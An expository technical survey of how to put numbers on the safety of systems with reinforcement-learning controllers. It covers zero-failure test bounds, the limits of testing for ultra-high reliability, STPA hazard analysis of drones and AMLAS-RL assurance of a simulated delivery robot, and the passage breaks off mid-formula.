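# Quantitative safety assessment of systems that include reinforcement learning components

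## Reinforcement learning in a larger system, and what a safety figure means

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions bring more reward. Training produces a controller, a rule that turns measurements into commands. Engineers now try such controllers in satellites, cars, aircraft and software agents, where the learned rule is one part among sensors, motors, conventional software and human operators. Somebody has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use, and in aviation and several other fields that decision requires a figure for dangerous failures per hour, per mile or per mission.

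*LeLaR* (2025), for example, describes a learned controller that turns the nanosatellite InnoCube to point in a chosen direction and holds it there. The developers trained the controller entirely in simulation, then ran it in orbit. They compared its performance in orbit with the simulated results and with the satellite's default controller, which computes each correction from the pointing error and its rate of change.

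RL researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. For satellite pointing, a state could be the satellite's orientation and spin rate, and an action could be a torque about each axis. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R assigns a number to each such step, which could be larger the closer the satellite points to its target. A policy maps each state to an action, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights over a very large number of attempts. Simulation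 suits this training because an untrained policy acts more or less at random and could set a real satellite tumbling.

### What makes a learned policy hard to assess

Developers usually freeze the weights before use. The policy is then a fixed piece of software, and much of what follows about testing holds for any software. However, a programmer writes conventional control software from a specification, so a reviewer can ask what each part is for, which isn't possible with a network's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, conclude that engineers have to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check or guard them from outside while they run.

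The policy also works in a closed loop, because each steering command changes where the car is a moment later and therefore what its cameras record. An image classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next. Changing the driving policy therefore changes the mix of situations the car encounters. A log of careful human driving contains few of the awkward positions a learned driver can steer a car into, so a low error rate on that log is weak evidence about the error rate on the road.

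Errors can also accumulate over a long mission. A controller that issues ten commands a second makes 360,000 decisions in a ten-hour mission. If each decision has the same small, independent probability p of causing a failure, the mission fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^360,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used this model at NASA to calculate that a target of one failure in a billion such missions requires a p of about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. For a learned policy in a closed loop, the independence assumption is probably too optimistic, because a slightly wrong command leaves the system in a less familiar state, where the next command is more likely to be wrong too. An assessor who counts the outcomes of whole missions does not have to model this dependence between errors.

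High reward is a poor measure of safety. Suppose that a completed mission earns 100 points and a crash loses 1,000. A policy that crashes once in a thousand missions averages 98.9 points, so training will favour it over a slower policy that never crashes but earns 98. A heavier penalty would reverse the order, but someone has to choose the penalty. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on safe RL and found no general definition of risk in them. They also noted that experts in the application often choose the reward values. An assessor therefore has to define failure separately from reward and count failures.

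A failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted in a simulator or on the real system. Developers can narrow the difference between the two, called the simulation gap, enough for working demonstrations. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, trained a network in a physics simulator to replace the standard motion control of Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot, and then ran it aboard the International Space Station. But showing that a system worked once is much weaker than showing that it rarely fails. Training reinforces whatever succeeds in the simulator, including manoeuvres that succeed only because the simulator models friction or sensor delay slightly wrongly. If the assessor tests the policy in the same simulator, those manoeuvres succeed again. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards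 provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that testing in simulation may underestimate risk because of such discrepancies.

### What the number refers to

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some environmental conditions. For example, a drone that has lost a motor is in a hazardous state, and whether anyone is hurt depends on whether people are underneath. The failure probability is the chance that a defined unsafe event occurs during a given mission, hour or mile of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that dangerous flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

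A failure probability is undefined until someone specifies the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of situations the system will meet in use. For example, a policy might fail in 1 of every 1,000 missions in gusty wind and never in calm air. Its overall failure probability is then 1 in 100,000 where 1 percent of missions are gusty, but 1 in 10,000 where 10 percent are.

He and colleagues put these pieces into one expression. Let x be a scenario, meaning a whole sequence of events, and let f(x) be 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then

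residual risk = E[f(x)] = Σ P(x) · f(x),

where the sum runs over all scenarios and P(x) is the probability of each. In their formulation P depends on the dynamics of the system as well as on those of the environment. That is the closed loop again: the policy affects both how often a scenario arises and how it ends. If some failures are worse than others, f can measure severity, and the same sum gives expected harm.

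A safety figure for the learned component can easily be mistaken for one about the whole system. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) treats the accuracy of a sensor as a property of a component, but safety as largely meaningful only in the context of a system. If a policy issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and a monitor stops 99 out of 100 such commands, the system fails once in 100,000 hours. This assumes that the 99 percent rate holds for the dangerous commands this particular policy issues. A system can also be less safe than its policy's record suggests, for example when a policy with no recorded failures drives a vehicle with bad brakes.

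Bloomfield and Rushby describe a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and argue that effort should go into safe use. Once a system has a specific purpose, engineers can list its hazards and derive how dependable each part has to be, which they cannot do from a model's generic properties. The argument is strongest for something like a satellite. It weakens as the learned part performs more of the system's functions, because the external check then probably needs AI as well, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge.

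### What a run of failure-free tests proves

Suppose that an assessor runs a policy through n missions, each an independent draw from the operational profile, and none of them fails. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n.

A large p makes a clean record unlikely. The assessor picks a tolerable rate of error, conventionally 5 percent, and finds the p at which a clean record would have just that chance:

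(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The resulting p is the zero-failure bound at 95 percent confidence. If the failure probability were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence means that the method sets the bound too low in at most 5 percent of uses, not that this particular system has a 95 percent probability of lying below the bound.

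For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 missions, the equation gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 = 29,956, so the assessor needs about 30,000 missions without a failure. A hundred satellite manoeuvres without a failure would support a limit of only about 3 percent.

The test can also fail systems that are safe enough to pass. One failure in the 30,000 missions raises the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the assessor would need about 47,400 missions in total, with no further failure, to bring it back down. Even a policy with a failure rate one-tenth of the original limit has about one chance in four of failing at least once in 30,000 missions.

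If a system runs continuously with a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the probability of t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives t ≈ 3/λ, the failure-free time needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, that is about 3 billion hours, which would take one unit 342,000 years, or 10,000 units running day and night 34 years.

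All of this depends on independent missions from the right profile, a reliable way of recognising failures, and a system that does not change. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, regard independence as approximate at best when each test is a single decision, because successive decisions influence one another. They also show that claims based on coarse records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously. For example, if a log records four failures of a safety monitor but not their type, the assessor cannot tell whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake.

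Retraining breaks the condition that the system stays the same, because new weights make a new component. Strictly speaking, the count of missions then restarts from zero. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary bug fixes: a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and only a long run without failures afterwards gives confidence that the fix did no such harm.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that relying on an old version's record can make the assessment of a new version too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be better. The paper uses Bayesian inference, in which the assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible values of p, called the prior, and updates it on the test results. Suppose the old version had a 90 percent chance of being a good system that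 fails once in 100,000 missions, and a 10 percent chance of being a bad one that fails once in 10. The new version is the same except that its bad case fails once in 1,000. If the new version completes a thousand missions without failure, an assessor who used the old prior would practically rule out the bad case and expect a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. But those missions are much weaker evidence against a system that fails once in 1,000, so the correct expectation is about 5 in 100,000.

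Some evidence from before a change can still be used afterwards, but it counts for much less. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) ask the assessor for only a few beliefs and compute the worst conclusion consistent with them. In their worked example, an automated car goes from winter to summer driving in one city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14 to 9 percent. The assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can count as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The software stays the same in the example, and they leave software changes for future work.

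### Why testing alone does not reach one in a billion

The figure of one in a billion per hour comes from civil aviation, where it is the maximum allowed rate of catastrophic failure conditions. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this limit excessive, because across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still gives a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they think it is hard to show that any system meets the limit.

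Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure over ten hours is one in a billion. A single unit would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years. They then considered two ways to avoid such long tests. One was to extrapolate from how much debugging improves reliability. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

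The other way around the problem was redundancy. Three teams write three versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But establishing independence at that level would also take an infeasible amount of testing, and where researchers could measure independence, it did not hold. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Two policies trained in the same simulator may also fail together, since both inherit its mistakes.

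Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test fast. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.32 years of testing. They thought this irrelevant to real-time control systems, which receive ten or more inputs a second. Modern simulation might seem to make enough testing possible for these systems too. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors gets through 3 billion simulated hours in under two weeks.

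Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument two decades later and agreed that cheap computing had eased the statistical limit. They wrote that the doubt was now about whether the test harness is trustworthy and whether the oracle, the procedure that decides if a run was correct, judges correctly. For a learned policy, the simulator is part of the harness. If the simulated and real distributions of outcomes differ by a total probability δ, the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one by as much as δ. A claimed failure probability of one in a billion therefore requires δ to be smaller than that, and simulation cannot measure δ, however many hours are run.

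In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini use prior belief to examine what else might count as evidence. They show that an assessor who begins in ignorance and sees t₀ hours without failure should give even odds to another t₀ hours without failure. Such an assessor would therefore need a billion failure-free hours of testing to give even odds to another billion. Anyone who wants more confidence than the testing alone supports must already have most of that confidence, and grounds for it, before the test begins.

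The record of the development method is one possible ground. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 percent after ten successes. Repeated training runs could easily supply a large n, but "success" here means that each earlier policy met the extreme target, and checking that is the original problem. Structural models, which calculate the reliability of a whole from that of its parts, work well for hardware wear but badly for design faults that the model leaves out. Mathematical proof can establish properties of a design outright, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expected a combination of all these to support somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not nearly strong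 enough for the most extreme targets. In 2011 they also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it.

They did offer a way to keep the weak point in view. If an argument for safety depends on an assumption A, the assessor can suppose that the system fails whenever A is false, which gives

P(failure) ≤ P(failure, given A) + P(A is false).

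A proof or a very long simulation can make the first term minute. It does nothing for the second.

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on measuring it, and found neither very appealing. Littlewood and Strigini were more hopeful about design, because engineers can keep safety-critical functions small and separate, and arrange the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be almost perfect. They cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant with a stricter target needs separate protection as well. Testing can also demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000, with 30,000 failure-free demands.

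## Small drones: identifying hazards before estimating their probability

A failure probability covers only events defined as failures. In He and colleagues' expression for residual risk, f(x) represents that definition. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) defines a safe landing for a vehicle that learned to land in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The landing must meet six conditions at touchdown: the vehicle is near its target, its vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch are within limits, and both legs make firm contact. One controller had a success rate of 95.7 percent, against a requirement of 95 percent. With a budget of 100 test landings, Jiang and Yang calculated only a 57 percent probability that its true rate exceeded the requirement. More landings would resolve that uncertainty, but no number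 of them would reveal that the vehicle passes very close to a bystander as it descends, because none of the six conditions concerns bystanders.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how serious such a gap can be. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced a false touchdown signal, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a hypothetical safety assessment in which a false signal requires all three touchdown sensors to fail, with a likelihood of one in a billion. Even if that figure were correct, the lander would still crash, because unfolding the legs can produce the signal without any sensor failing.

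### How STPA finds hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this kind. Older methods mostly examine how each part can fail and the consequences. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact badly. The STPA handbook sets out four steps.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or a wrecked vehicle, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a condition of the whole system, such as the drone being within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. A faulty distance sensor is a possible cause of that hazard, rather than a hazard itself. Analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram that shows every human or machine controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives.

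The third step is to find unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller

- does not give it,
- gives it,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order,
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Each entry has to state a context, because few commands are always dangerous. For the lander, one entry would be "the controller disables the thrusters while the lander is in the air."

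In the last step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could occur. Thomas sorts the possibilities into four classes: the controller gives the command despite having correct information, the controller gives it based on bad information, the machinery receives a command the controller never gave, or the machinery receives no command but acts as if it had. For the first class, an analyst studying the lander would ask what stops the software from cutting the engines while its sensors correctly show that it is still in the air. The obvious safeguard is a rule that the landing signal must be active at the moment the engines are cut. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this rule and the safety assessment overlooked the omission.

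STPA produces safety requirements but no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case and to record an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how a US Air Force team used the method before flight tests of the XQ-58A, a large drone flown by an RL policy. The team assumed that the policy could do anything at any time and asked whether the surrounding safeguards would be adequate. Software limited the size of each command but allowed dangerous combinations of commands. It also did not keep track of earlier commands, so the policy could swing the aircraft back and forth more and more violently. Testers could not easily change the speed and altitude limits at which the aircraft would disable the policy, so they could not test that mechanism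 without approaching the real limits. The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the policy was in control. These findings about the safeguards are useful, but because the analysis assumed that the policy could do anything, it could not show what the policy was likely to do.

### RL-STPA and the forest drone

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to examine the policy itself. A conventional drone has separate modules for navigation, obstacle avoidance and stability, whereas a single network can turn sensor readings directly into commands. Such a network has little inside it to draw as a control structure, so RL-STPA divides the mission instead. Analysts split the mission into subtasks by phase of flight, by expert judgement, or by grouping states in which the network's internal activity is similar. Developers train the policy on the whole mission, then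 test it on each subtask separately.

In those tests, the analysts deliberately disturb the system. The proposed disturbances include noisy, delayed or partly blocked sensors, sluggish motors, fog, moving obstacles and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. The analysts match the resulting failures to unsafe control actions. They can then restrict where the drone may fly, or they can change the reward and the training conditions, retrain, and repeat the analysis.

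The team tried this on a simulated quadcopter that delivers packages in a forest. The drone was modelled on the small Crazyflie 2.0 and had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The developers trained it for 20 million time steps and divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The detailed results are for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone had to fly around a tree to a point on the far side. The table lists the reported success rates and adds an upper 95 percent confidence bound on the failure rate, calculated from 20 flights.

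| Wind | Successful flights | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 22% |
| 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 65% |
| 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 78% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. Twenty flights are far too few to support that conclusion, because the result at 4.5 metres per second is compatible with a true failure rate of one flight in five.

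All 20 calm-air flights counted as successes because the drone did not crash, even though it broke the 0.25-metre limit, which the team had listed as a hazard. An assessor who counted hazards instead of crashes would get a higher failure rate from the same flights.

The team then added training stages at each wind level, each lasting 3 million time steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper leaves the results to later work, but a set of slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, reports that success rose from 55 to 95 percent once training included wind. This result appears to be for obstacle avoidance, not landing, because the 55 percent matches the obstacle-avoidance test in wind of 9 metres per second. The slides describe that wind as heavy, while the paper describes it as medium. The slides also report,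 contrary to the paper, that the drone kept its distance from obstacles in calm air.

If each percentage comes from 20 flights, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The new policy could still fail on up to 22 percent of flights in that wind. If the retrained policy had both the wind and the new penalty, it's also hard to say how much each contributed to the gain.

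The team's evidence on landing comes from a related framework. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) found that failure rates rose by up to 60 percent under combined disturbances that training had not prepared the policy for. Tests that vary only the wind would miss such combinations.

### What coverage counts

Senczyszyn and colleagues say that coverage guides their disturbance testing, but they give no formula for it. The simplest measure would be the share of listed test conditions that the developers have tried. Their list contains eight kinds of disturbance. Five levels of each would give 390,625 combinations, and testing each combination 20 times would take about 7.8 million flights. The published tests cover all five chosen wind levels but only a very small part of these combinations.

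Even complete coverage would not give a probability of harm, because it leaves out how often each condition occurs. Suppose one delivery site has no more than a light breeze 85 percent of the time, wind of 4.5 metres per second 10 percent of the time, 9 metres per second 4 percent and 18 metres per second 1 percent. If the success rates in the table are accurate, the drone would fail on about 3 percent of its flights around a tree. At a windier site, where the four shares are 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent, it would fail on 21 percent, even though the coverage of wind levels is identical. Methods for estimating rare failures also test dangerous conditions more often than they occur, but they then weight the results to correct for this.

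Coverage also depends on what people thought to put on the list. If nobody thought of power lines, testers can reach 100 percent without ever testing the drone against a line too thin for its laser scanner to detect. Adding power lines to the list would lower the coverage without making the drone any more dangerous.

### SAFE-RL: questions and evidence

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework for organizing safety evidence. It has three goals divided into ten subgoals. Developers attach questions about risk to these, and evidence to the questions. The result resembles an assurance case, the kind of structured safety argument that AMLAS-RL provides for ground robots.

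For the forest drone, one SAFE-RL question might be whether training included the winds at the delivery site, and the success rates at each wind level would be part of the evidence. RL-STPA could supply those rates, so the two methods fit together fairly well. SAFE-RL can also cover questions that flight tests do not address, such as whether the reward matches what the operator wants.

Dearstyne and colleagues tried the SAFE-RL framework in three applications of RL to small drones, but report no failure rates. The trials therefore suggest that developers can use the framework, but not that it makes a drone safer. Its practical advantage is that a reviewer can easily see which questions lack evidence, though not whether any questions are missing.

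### Can a list of hazards be complete?

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is reasonable for the types themselves, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the analyst still has to identify the contexts in which each type is dangerous, and no proof guarantees that the analyst will find them all. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes this step as highly dependent on the analyst's expertise.

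With a learned policy, analysts also have to decide what counts as a command. The forest drone's policy outputs low-level flight commands, and the analysts grouped a series of these under the name "obstacle avoidance". They listed four unsafe versions of it, including avoidance too weak to keep a safe distance. In the 9-metre wind, the drone's manoeuvres were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. Senczyszyn and colleagues put both under the entry for weak avoidance, although analysts following the handbook should also consider excessive commands. The simulator tests therefore revealed an unsafe behaviour missing from the list. They could hardly reveal omissions about injuries to people, the first loss on the team's list, because the obstacles in the reported tests were all trees.

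Thomas says the four classes of scenario let a reviewer check whether an analyst has skipped one, and suggests that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof would again apply only to the control structure as drawn. Thomas also reports that in every application so far, including nuclear, space, aviation and automotive projects, the new process found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. This is encouraging evidence for the process, although it comes from one of its developers. It is also a reason to doubt that any list of scenarios is complete, because the earlier analysts presumably thought theirs were good enough.

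Senczyszyn and colleagues say that RL-STPA is not guaranteed to find every way a loss could occur, and that disturbance tests may miss rare cases. They add that experts must define the subtasks by hand, that thorough testing takes a lot of computation, and that the analysis reveals correlations between conditions and failures rather than causes. The method also assumes that the simulator is faithful. Bowers and Thomas say that STPA need not be the only method used.

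An assessor who estimates the drone's failure probability is therefore assuming that the list contains every hazard that matters. This assumption can serve as A in Littlewood and Strigini's inequality. Simulated flights can reduce the probability of failure when A is true, but neither RL-STPA nor SAFE-RL provides a way to estimate the probability that A is false. If the assessor sees a 1 percent chance that a hazard is missing, they cannot use the inequality to show that the failure probability is below 1 percent, however many simulated flights succeed.

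## Ground robots: a safety argument built on measured probabilities

RL-STPA identified hazards for the forest drone but set no limit on how often each may occur. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) set such limits for a simulated delivery vehicle and ask whether their tests show that the vehicle meets them. Their framework, AMLAS-RL, organizes the limits, tests and results into an assurance case.

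An assurance case has to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the vehicle rarely hits obstacles", and divides it into narrower claims until a test report or a calculation can support each one. The claim about obstacles might depend on collisions being rare in the simulator and on the simulator resembling the real warehouse.

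### From AMLAS to AMLAS-RL

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. define what the learned component has to do for the system to be safe,
2. translate this into requirements that developers can test,
3. prepare the data,
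4. train the model,
5. verify it,
6. integrate it into the system and test the result.

Each stage adds evidence and a piece of the argument, and the guidance supplies patterns for writing the argument. If a stage fails, the developers may have to return to an earlier one. The method has spread beyond the University of York, where it began. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), lists AMLAS among the guidance that applicants can consider.

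The top claim in an AMLAS argument is that the learned component meets the safety requirements allocated to it. This rests on the assumption that those requirements are correct, and the acceptable level of risk is an input. An argument can therefore be faultless even if the vehicle crashes once in every ten missions, provided someone decided beforehand that this rate was acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues leave the decision about acceptable risk to the safety case for the whole system.

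AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. An RL policy generates its own data as it acts, so it has no fixed dataset to inspect. AMLAS-RL replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, which an independent team writes and the developers do not see. It applies AMLAS's data criteria to the simulator and the way it generates situations. The simulator should match the real sensors and surroundings, reproduce the physics correctly and cover the whole operating environment, and training should include the various situations in sensible proportions.

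### The delivery vehicle

The vehicle has two driven wheels and has to reach a goal in an area that contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. The zones stand for anything that could damage the cargo, such as radiation. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. Imrie and colleagues give it three safety requirements:

- it reaches the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6,
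- it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones,
- it hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The limit of 20 steps comes from a hazard study, which found that about 20 steps in total could put the cargo at substantial risk. The collision limit protects the people who would have to recover a damaged vehicle.

The policy is a neural network that receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speed of each wheel. The reward increases as the vehicle gets closer to the goal. Each step in a zone reduces the reward by 0.1, and a collision reduces it by 10. Neither the reward nor the range readings indicate how much energy is left.

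The internal test consisted of 1,000 trials with random placement. The verification team ran 500 more, then 250 that started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It used another 5,000 to build a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour. The table adds 95 percent confidence bounds to the reported results, lower for success and upper for collisions.

| Evidence | Trials | Reached goal | Lower bound | Collided | Upper bound | Average steps in unsafe zones |
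|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 57.6% | 7.56% | 9.1% | 15.94 |
| Verification, random start | 500 | 60.8% | 57.1% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 15.51 |
| Verification, start near obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 52.2% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 23.48 |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | 59.2% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 17.52 |

The bounds in the last row are calculated by reading the model's percentages as shares of the 5,000 trials, which is probably correct for a reason explained below. The collision figure for the internal test cannot be exact, because 7.56 percent of 1,000 is 75.6. The bound uses the nearest whole number, 76.

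In every row, about a third of the missions neither reached the goal nor hit the obstacle, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Successful missions in the internal test took about 89 steps on average and finished with 161 units of energy left. The stranded vehicles had nearly three times as many steps to reach the goal, so many of them were probably stuck or circling, and a larger battery might not help much.

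### What the trials prove

Imrie and colleagues compare each percentage directly with its limit and conclude that the randomly placed trials agree with the requirements. But a vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60 percent would succeed in at least 602 of 1,000 trials about 46 percent of the time, so a vehicle slightly below the limit would often pass too.

The bounds in the table use the Clopper–Pearson method, which works like the zero-failure bound but allows for failures. For the internal test, the bound is 57.6 percent, the success rate at which 602 or more successes in 1,000 trials would have a probability of only 5 percent. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the method because its error rate never exceeds the stated limit, while the error rate of the usual textbook formula can.

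None of the four samples shows with 95 percent confidence that the vehicle succeeds more than 60 percent of the time. Even pooling the 6,500 randomly placed trials raises the lower bound only to 59.4 percent. The evidence is stronger for the collision requirement. All three samples of randomly placed trials put the collision rate below 10 percent, but the trials near the obstacle do not.

The number of trials needed to demonstrate a success rate above 60 percent depends on how far the vehicle's true rate exceeds that limit. If the true rate is 60.4 percent, about 41,000 trials would give an even chance of demonstrating this, and about 93,000 would give an 80 percent chance. If the true rate were 65 percent, 600 trials would be enough for an 80 percent chance. Improving the policy would probably be easier than running tens of thousands of trials. The team also has to choose the number of trials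 in advance because, as Budde and colleagues explain, checking after every trial and stopping as soon as the result looks precise enough can make the stated confidence too high.

The separate verification plan matters because AMLAS-RL allows developers to train several candidates and send the one with the best internal results to verification. Suppose five candidates each succeed 58 percent of the time. Each has an 11 percent chance of scoring at least 60 percent in 1,000 trials, but the chance that at least one of them will is 43 percent. Fresh trials remove the advantage of picking the best of several results, provided the developers do not keep submitting new candidates until one passes.

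Imrie and colleagues conclude from the 250 trials near the obstacle that the vehicle fails the success requirement there, and advise returning to stage three. The advice is sensible, but the measured success rate is weak evidence for it. A vehicle with a true rate of 60 percent would score this low or lower in about 24 percent of such tests. It's also unclear whether the limit of 0.6 applies to each starting position or to all missions together. If it applies to all missions, the random trials already include starts near the obstacle as often as random placement produces them.

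The vehicle did not reach stage six, deployment. Imrie and colleagues suggest that developers could add shielding if integration tests revealed dangerous behaviour. Shielding replaces a dangerous command with a safe one.

### Why an average does not establish a limit

The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in the unsafe zones, but the team measured the average over missions, which was 15.51 steps in the 500 verification trials. The average would be almost the same if half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 31 steps there, breaking the limit. With an average of 15.51, up to 74 percent of the missions could have exceeded the limit. Crashes can also lower the average, because a vehicle that hits the obstacle early spends no more time in the zones.

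The 250 missions that started near the obstacle averaged 23.48 steps, above the limit of 20. No mission can last longer than 250 steps, so at least four must have exceeded the limit.

The obvious remedy is to count the missions that exceed 20 steps. The requirement would then need a tolerated probability, like the other two, because no number of trials can prove that a violation never happens. If none of 500 missions exceeded 20 steps, the zero-failure bound would be 0.6 percent.

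Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all possible step limits at once. With 500 missions and 95 percent confidence, the observed share of missions above any limit is within 6.1 percentage points of the true share. This would suit the delivery vehicle, because the hazard study put the danger at "around 20" steps and someone may later want to check 15 or 25.

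The reported averages also have no error margins. The usual formula for a margin assumes that the sample represents extreme values well. Budde and colleagues tested it on a model in which a rare, very large value determines the average. With 500 simulations per interval, their 95 percent intervals contained the true average only 39 percent of the time. The delivery vehicle's zone times cannot exceed 250 steps, so the problem should be milder there, but a few missions stuck in a zone could still change the average considerably.

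### Probabilistic model checking

In probabilistic model checking, an analyst builds a mathematical model with a known probability for every step, writes a question about it in a formal language, and has a program such as PRISM calculate the answer. The calculation covers every path through the model, so it adds no sampling error. The answer can still be wrong for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

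For a fully trained policy, the model is often a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. It resembles an MDP without the choice of actions, since the policy has already made that choice. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current one.

In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) built such a chain at the University of Liverpool for a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. Its policy learned to avoid obstacles in a simulated maze. There are too many possible combinations of laser readings to list, so the team grouped them by distance to the nearest obstacle. Distances over 3 metres count as negligible risk, three closer bands represent increasing risk, and a crash is a separate state.

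The team then recorded missions and counted the moves between states. If nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, the estimated probability of that move is

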